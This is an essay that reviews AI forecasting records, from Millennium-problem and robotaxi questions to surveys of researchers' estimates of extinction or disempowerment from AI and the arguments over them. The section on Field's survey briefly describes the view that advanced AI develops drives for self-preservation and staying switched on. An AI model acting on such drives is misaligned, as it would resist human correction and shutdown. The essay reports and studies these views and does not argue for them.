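This forecasting question has not been resolved yet. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives its wording in an appendix. A "Yes" requires "credible reports" from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without the AI. If there are no credible reports by the deadline, the answer is "No".

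The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the institute's evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". Some experts could object to the proof. Scientific American explains that the proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows but many mathematicians had not imagined as part of it.

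On December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance" in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists the hypothesis as mathematically solved, though the institute still labels it "active".

It seems easier to settle whether AI's help was substantial. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI credits mathematicians and AI models working together, and the question's wording allows joint work.

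The timing is less clear because the question can be read in two ways. A loose reading requires only a public statement from the institute that a proof exists, and the December update may already come close to that. If the question is read strictly, the solution must meet the institute's prize conditions, which include general acceptance by mathematicians and at least two years since publication in a suitable outlet, so no solution from 2026 could qualify before late 2028.

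Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, used the strict reading. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that the two-year rule let him put the probability for 2027 near zero, and he gave it 2%. His forecasts for 2030 and 2040 were 40% and 80%, well above the median expert's. He also noted that the only prize so far came seven years after publication. A similar delay now would push the prize decision to about 2033, in time for the 2040 question but too late for the 2030 one, even if the forecaster was right about the mathematics.

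#### Working out the scores

A "Yes" for 2040 now looks very likely, so it is possible to work out how the forecasts would do. Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest version is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

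Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If AI's contribution counts, the experts' forecasts for 2040 score as follows:

- lower quartile, 30%: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- median, 60%: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- upper quartile, 81%: (0.81 − 1)² = 0.036

The upper-quartile expert isn't necessarily a much better forecaster, even though the lower-quartile expert's score is almost 14 times as bad. If the event really had a 30% chance as of September 2025, the lower-quartile expert gave the right probability and scored worse only because the event happened, while the expert who said 81% was too high and scored better by luck.

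A better way to judge what one question shows is to compare the probabilities people gave to the result. The upper-quartile expert gave it 81%, which is 2.7 times the lower-quartile expert's 30%. If you had thought both equally likely to be the better judge of AI mathematics, you should now be about 73% confident in the one who said 81%. That is a meaningful change from 50%, but far from certainty. The result is also only weak evidence of how well either expert would predict anything other than mathematics.

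Testing whether someone's probabilities are reliable takes many questions. If an expert gives 30% to a hundred unrelated events and about 30 happen, those forecasts are well calibrated. The Riemann proof doesn't count as another test, because LEAP asked only whether one Millennium problem would be solved, and the first solution settles that question.

Metaculus (2024), a forecasting website, asked when an AI working independently would solve a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median of 17 forecasts was December 2035. The question's conditions are stricter than LEAP's, so this forecast could still turn out about right even though the mathematics came nine years before that date.

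### Experts who expected too much

AI's founders made the opposite mistake. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years later, in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine would match an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

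Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time. Their programs could already prove theorems and play simple games, and they seem to have assumed that tasks people find easier would follow. Researchers now call the flaw in that assumption Moravec's paradox. Machines can easily do some things people find hard, such as long calculations, and still struggle with things a small child can do, such as picking up a toy.

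#### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts this as a miss. In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but still right about the direction. By then the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Better image analysis does not replace the whole job, because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order, and take responsibility for the result.

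Driverless cars were also late. In 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that more than a million of the company's cars would be able to work as robotaxis the following year, but none did. Waymo, the market leader, was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* estimates that this was only 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States.

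#### Company leaders since 2025

Some recent forecasts also expected progress too soon. Of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025 came true. Besides Hinton's, the failed predictions were that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), be smarter than any human (Musk) and join the workforce as agents (Sam Altman of OpenAI). The site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often experts are right.

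Marking forecasts only as hits or misses also hides delays, because an event that happens six months after its deadline counts the same as one that never happens. Todd took delays into account when he compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had expected the slowest progress, AI experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He found that you would have done well to expect what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

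*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in a July update. At 65%, a year's worth of predicted progress takes about 18 months. They were grading their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combined them, since averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories had already given 75% in February. Still, *AI 2027*, which many people thought absurd, was much less wrong than the XPT's forecasts.

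#### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how much AI currently helps them. In early 2025, METR tested this with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

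Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The trial's more lasting finding is that the developers could not tell that AI had slowed them down, even after months of tasks. The trial does not show that AI slows down developers in general, because the sample was small, the plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and these developers knew their code so well that any newcomer would have struggled to help.

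METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited developers took about 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. This suggests the tools had become useful enough to distort the comparison.

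#### Famous mistakes

Stories about famous scientists are weaker evidence than any of these scores. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon after reading about the speech. Like Wilbur Wright's pessimism about flight, this shows that an expert can be wrong but not how often, because people remember such stories for the expert's mistake.

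The same objection applies to Simon and Minsky, whom sceptics cite to show that experts are too excited. Someone could make experts look always too cautious or always too excited by choosing which stories to tell. The XPT avoids this problem because its organisers wrote down the questions and collected every answer before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Do the mistakes depend on the type of question?

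These errors look less random when taken together. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks several years ahead, but their one-year forecasts have been roughly right. They have overestimated progress on robotaxis and in hospitals. Their record on adoption is mixed, since revenue grew faster than expected and public concern grew more slowly.

We might expect such a pattern because a benchmark gives developers a clear target and a quick way to check success, so they can train models to do well on it. A robotaxi has to cope with rare events on real streets, and its operator needs permission and vehicles before opening in a new city. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but can only discharge slowly. Software that people can buy with a credit card can be put to use much faster, which may be why revenue did not follow the same pattern as robotaxis.

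But much of the apparent pattern could come from how people collected the forecasts. The forecasts that underestimated progress come mainly from surveys of hundreds of people. Those about radiologists and driverless cars were bold statements by famous individuals, including Musk, who had products to sell. A survey of ordinary experts in 2016 might have been more cautious about radiology.

The XPT used the same method to forecast software and physical technology. Its participants expected AI scores to rise more slowly than they did, and expected faster progress on hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines than occurred. This fits the idea that people underestimate progress in software and overestimate it in physical technology, but the evidence on physical technology comes from only two climate questions, neither of which involves AI.

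Tournaments also need clear questions, and the most important questions about AI are vague. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* warns that the well-defined questions in tournaments don't represent the messiness of real situations. The XPT, for example, asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "Yes" would be another large surprise, but it would partly depend on how Bostrom uses the term.

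LEAP's question about robotaxis is a fairer test of the pattern, because LEAP has recorded a large group's forecasts about a physical task and the outcome is not yet known. Mayland started from robotaxis' 0.27% share of American ride-hailing trips and assumed it would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 after three doublings and 17.3% in 2030 after six. The median expert expected 7.3% for 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked Mayland about the difference, he guessed that he had given more weight to regulation and physical obstacles. If the share ends up near 2%, the experts will again have overestimated progress on a physical task.

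## What risk do AI researchers assign to advanced AI?

Nobody will be able to check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against the outcome, as they will with LEAP's robotaxi forecasts by 2030. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to check, and if it survives, that won't show that a 5% estimate was too high. Readers can still check who gave each estimate, what question they were answering, and how much the answers change with the wording.

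### Four versions of one question

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in four ways. In one question, which almost all respondents answered, they asked people to assume HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later they asked each person one of three direct questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

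| What respondents estimated | Period | Answers | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | Long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | No limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | No limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
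| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

For future AI advances with no time limit, the 1,321 respondents gave a median risk of 5%, which made headlines, but a mean of 16.2%. Half of them answered 5% or less, so that half contributes at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half contributes at least 13.7 points, so their answers average at least 27%. The higher mean therefore reflects a large group of researchers who think the risk is far above 5%, not just a few extreme pessimists.

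The median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, although it should have been lower than the median for the general question, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. A terrorist might also use AI to design a virus, for example. Perhaps people find a disaster more likely when the question includes a cause they can imagine.

Limiting the question to the next 100 years left the median at 5%. Either researchers think nearly all of the danger falls within a century, or many of them say 5% when they mean "small, but I can't rule it out".

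The question about five outcomes produced the lowest mean, which is also odd, because assuming that HLMI exists should raise people's estimates, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. The same people answered this question and one of the direct ones, so a difference in the sample can't explain the lower mean. They probably gave lower figures because they had to divide the probability among five outcomes, while the direct questions mentioned only disaster.

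The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, but this may not mean that researchers had become less worried, because the means for the two direct questions asked in both years hardly changed. They went from 15.7% to 16.2% for future AI advances and from 20.5% to 19.4% for loss of control.

In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought a good outcome from HLMI was more likely than a bad one. Nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. It is consistent to expect a good outcome and still see a 5% risk of an extremely bad one, as a surgeon does when recommending an operation that kills one patient in twenty.

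Seniority made little difference. Of researchers with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. On the direct questions, the median answer was 5% in both universities and industry, but 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia.

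### Superforecasters, other experts and safety leaders

Participants in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues list the median estimates by group. The table shows them alongside responses to the most comparable question in the 2023 survey and the AI safety leaders' answers.

| Group | Fieldwork | What they estimated | Median |
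|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | June to October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | June to October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts | June to October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 general experts on existential risk | June to October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
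| 655 conference authors | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, cause not stated | 25% |

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from how the questions were worded. The XPT asked only about extinction, while the conference authors and safety leaders could also count a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. One safety leader put the risk of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

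The question the safety leaders answered also did not name AI as the cause. Most of them probably had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of the probability they assigned came from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% is therefore the group's estimate of total risk, though the group worries mainly about AI.

Still, the safety leaders and the conference authors were asked about similar outcomes over similar periods, so wording can't explain most of the difference between their answers. Some readers of the safety leaders' results objected that the organisers of their summit had invited people partly because those people already shared certain ideas. Even this group's answers varied widely, from 5% to 95%. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 were 70% or more.

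In the XPT, AI experts put the risk from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, in percentage points, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Their estimates for a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, were 20% and 9%.

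Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This suggests that people's estimates of AI risk partly reflect how fragile they think civilisation is, a belief that has little to do with knowledge of AI.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use resources to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The groups were also small, and the plausible range for the AI experts' median ran from about 0.5% to 10%, so the tournament can't show whether they were more or less worried than the general experts on existential risk.

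Other surveys of researchers give different figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. They also cite a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, in which 36% of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Those who agreed did not necessarily think such a catastrophe was likely, since "plausible" could cover anything from one chance in a thousand to one in two.

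### Why do so few name extinction as their main worry?

The University College London (UCL) survey from June and July 2024 seems to suggest the opposite. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 people who answered, about 126 (3.4%) named existential risk. The team presents this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and policy.

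No single worry was common. The most frequent were malicious use (10.6% of answers), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). The team counted existential risk separately from related fears such as "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). If no answer fell under more than one of these headings, 8.4% of people named existential risk or something close to it.

That is a generous upper limit, because the team could give one answer up to three labels and some worries about control concerned ordinary high-stakes decisions. But it shows that the result depends heavily on how the coders defined their categories. Karanam, who did most of the coding, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers' concerns are much more immediate than extinction, but also warns that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because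 a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

The UCL result is consistent with a 5% median, because respondents named their top priority in the UCL survey and estimated a probability in the 2023 survey. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% but are certain that AI will spread misinformation. They might all name misinformation as their main worry. If they took both surveys, their median estimate of extinction risk would be 5%, and none of them would put existential risk first.

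In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh in the ranking by extreme concern. Most respondents also thought the problem of AI doing what people ask for rather than what they want was very important or among the most important in the field, but they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

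But UCL's result raises the question of whether researchers mean the 5% literally. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, probably far more than anything else on UCL's list would cause. Someone who took their own 5% literally and ranked their worries by expected deaths would put extinction first.

People often worry more about immediate problems than about unlikely disasters. A patient with a 5% chance of a fatal heart attack may complain mostly about back pain, because it hurts every day. Or many researchers may not fully believe the probability they gave. In the 2023 survey, 55% thought that other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Neither survey asked people to explain how their probability fitted with their priorities.

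### Do the questions presuppose danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He explained why in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In his view, researchers should analyse each risk carefully and work out how to reduce it, rather than be asked how much people should worry.

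His most specific objection is that some questions included the assumption that someone will eventually build HLMI, which not every researcher accepts. The question about five outcomes did include it, but the direct questions didn't, so someone who thinks HLMI is impossible could have answered 0%. The median answers to these direct questions were 5% or 10%, so the assumption can't have produced the headline figure.

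Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying the mechanism, the AI's capabilities or the timeframe. He is right that the questions were vague, but more detail might not have lowered the answers. The median was highest for the only direct question that included a mechanism, loss of control.

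Questions that put sceptics off could also bias the sample. According to Grace and colleagues, 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. If they had all stayed and given an extremely bad outcome no chance, the share of respondents who gave it at least 5% would have fallen from 57.8% to 48.9%, and the median would have fallen just below 5%. That assumption is extreme, since many of them probably left because they were busy, and it still would not change the result much.

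A much larger group never opened the survey. Katja Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to the concern that this could bias the results. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people had no obvious reason to base their decision to take part on their views about extinction. She also looked at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction, and their median was also 5%.

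This is good evidence that worried researchers were not heavily overrepresented in the survey. Some kinds of sceptic may still have stayed away, and Grace acknowledges that a few did. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose authors might have answered differently.

#### Percentages and odds

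People may give higher risk estimates when asked for a percentage. The XPT team also surveyed college graduates, and asked some of them for odds in the form "1 in X" after showing them examples of low probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their estimates of AI risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in percentages. A drop of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

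AI Impacts doubts that the 2023 respondents made the same mistake. Someone who meant one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. Many respondents also answered 10% or more, and it is hard to believe they all meant tiny fractions of a percent. AI researchers use probabilities at work, so they may be less easily swayed than the public.

These are good reasons to think the effect would be smaller among researchers, but it could be a thousand times smaller and still matter. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said in a discussion of the results that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The best test would be to give AI researchers both versions, as the 2023 survey did with its questions about dates.

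#### Should anyone ask for predictions?

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that it treats researchers as people with special access to the future, and hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents do any careful analysis before they answer.

Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. People had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses show that this is false. Governments also have to guess, because any decision to speed up AI or regulate it depends on an estimate of how large the benefits and harms will be. She does not think the forecasts are reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for more serious study.

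Her defence works well against the claim that nobody is worried. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and no plausible correction would reduce them to a small minority. It works less well as support for a policy that would make sense at a 5% risk but not at 0.5%, because the wording of the question might account for a difference that large.

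The complaint that probabilities hide disagreement is fair when applied to news reports that quote only the median, but the survey itself recorded a great deal of disagreement. UCL's own question is no more neutral than the ones UCL criticises, because asking people which one thing worries them most assumes that something does. People rejected that assumption, by naming nothing, in only 1.4% of answers.

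The 5% covers both human extinction and permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of it refers to each. It also acknowledges that some respondents wrote comments about dangers other than extinction. The headline that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates their answers.

### Are calm researchers just unfamiliar with the arguments?

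*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey from a summer fellowship, apparently in 2024. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the same fellowship. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

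About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though someone who puts the risk at 1% could easily agree with that. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

#### Tools and agents

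Field describes two camps. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that someone can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and are more likely to want AGI built slowly or not at all.

Field's survey shows that these beliefs tend to go together, but this is weaker evidence that researchers form two camps than it sounds. Height and weight also tend to go together, yet most people are neither tall and heavy nor short and light. Most of Field's respondents could also be somewhere in the middle.

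#### The missing vocabulary

In the paper's detailed results, 21% of the experts knew the idea of "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.

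The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other participants. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

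The link is weak, however. The strongest correlation was −0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people can always turn AI off, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Familiarity had almost no connection with whether people thought researchers should be concerned.

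Self-selection could produce the same link. Suppose two students read the same introduction to AI safety. One finds it alarming, reads ten more papers and learns the terms. The other finds it far-fetched and goes back to computer vision. Years later, a survey would find the second student unconcerned and unfamiliar with the terms, but the lack of concern came first. Safety researchers in the sample strengthen the pattern, because their job requires them to know these terms and most of them chose it out of concern.

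Field found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A sceptic could conclude from this that ignorance explains alarm, but the evidence is as poor as it is for the reverse argument.

A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field tried this by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern after participants read the texts, but not by enough to rule out chance.

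That is weak evidence against the idea that unworried researchers would become concerned if they heard the arguments. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. They also spent only a few minutes on one excerpt, far less than it takes to know a field.

In the 2023 survey, too, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher answers to the direct extinction questions. Their median was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already worried.

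The survey's appendix reports a much larger gap: 71% of those who had thought a lot about the question gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little about it. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 38% for all respondents, because they could be right only if hardly anyone who had thought about it a moderate amount gave such an answer. The difference between 9% and 5% is safer to use, and it suggests that researchers who have barely considered the question are less worried but far from certain that AI is safe.

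### Signatures and surveys in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about AI that automates AI research. They warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will grow too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

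The statement is milder than it may appear. The signers asked for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself, and they gave no probability of disaster. The best-known earlier statement, from the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, named extinction outright and compared it with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2026) calls the new wording careful and slightly vague, and suggests this may reflect the companies' dealings with regulators. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and government concerns had delayed the full release of an OpenAI model.

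People can give an anonymous answer of 5% without risking anything, but those who sign a statement show that they will express their concern where their employer, colleagues and investors can see it. Signatures can also help people act together. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. The signers say that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, which may be why people who see a serious risk keep building the technology.

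But a list of names can't show how common a view is. The 1,171 signers might be a large or small share of the staff who saw the statement, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never got round to it. A survey can measure how many people disagree. It can also distinguish people who put the risk at 2% from those who put it at 60%, though both could sign the same statement.

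In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread well beyond safety campaigners.

In the 2023 survey, by contrast, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Some researchers probably changed their minds after three years of rapid progress, but the two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier question was about all AI progress worldwide and did not offer stopping as an answer. Researchers who favour a slowdown also don't necessarily expect a catastrophe. They may be worried about jobs, fraud or misinformation, the kind of concern that most of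 UCL's respondents named.

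## If current AI is limited, is long-term risk low?

A common reason for dismissing these risk estimates is that today's AI is too limited to threaten humanity. In steps, the argument is:

1. Current AI systems are far from human level.
2. So human-level AI is a long way off.
3. So the risk of existential catastrophe is low, or at least nobody needs to work on it yet.

The last step concludes both that the risk is low and that it is not yet time to act, and these need different support. Waiting can be right even if the risk is high. For example, a homeowner can be certain that the roof will leak one day and still be right to leave it until next summer.

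### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most famous version of this argument at a conference in March 2016: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, which he first posted on Quora, Ng added "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" and described current AI as "still very limited".

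In a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that as someone who shipped AI products he saw no "realistic path" from the technology of the time to the disasters that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking feared. He also complained, in remarks that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) published, that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of job losses.

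The comparison with overpopulation on Mars is misleading, partly because a population grows slowly and visibly. There would be decades of warning and time to stop sending people. Anyone who accepts the comparison is assuming that dangerous AI would also give plenty of warning. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Stuart Russell also objects that nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, while people are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

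Yann LeCun made a more careful version of this argument in 2015, according to a summary in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"). He thought human-level AI was not near, but accepted that it would raise important issues once it was near. He wanted people to discuss the risk but not act on it yet. His argument assumes there will be time to deal with the risk later, even if the risk is high.

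### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to support the argument with data. In March 2016 the AAAI sent his one-question poll to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions to AI. He asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results from the 80 fellows who replied (41%):

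| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He published the poll in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat to humanity. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as evidence that experts weren't worried. Bostrom also expected human-level AI later than the typical researcher in his survey. Dafoe and Russell asked whether we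 should also ignore the risks of climate change because the worst effects are more than 25 years away.

Dafoe and Russell then cited Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, which did ask about risk. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the hundred replied, and "bad on balance" covers outcomes far milder than extinction, so this is weaker support than it sounds. But they didn't need the survey to refute Etzioni's reading of his poll.

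In his published response, Etzioni defended the poll as "unique data" on the risk of AI, but did not answer the objection that it contained no question about risk. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

His poll shows that in 2016 very few senior researchers expected superintelligence by 2041. It shows little about what they expected after 2041, because someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have ticked the same box as someone who expected it in 2500.

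### From distance to dates

Even if everyone agreed how far current systems are from human level, they would need to know the speed of progress to estimate when AI will get there. As a rough illustration, in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had about even odds of completing a software task that takes a person 12 hours, a length METR calls the model's time horizon. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings. That will take about four years, until mid-2030, if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 15 years, until around the end of 2040, if each doubling takes two years. Neither date is a forecast of human-level AI, which would have to do much more than software.

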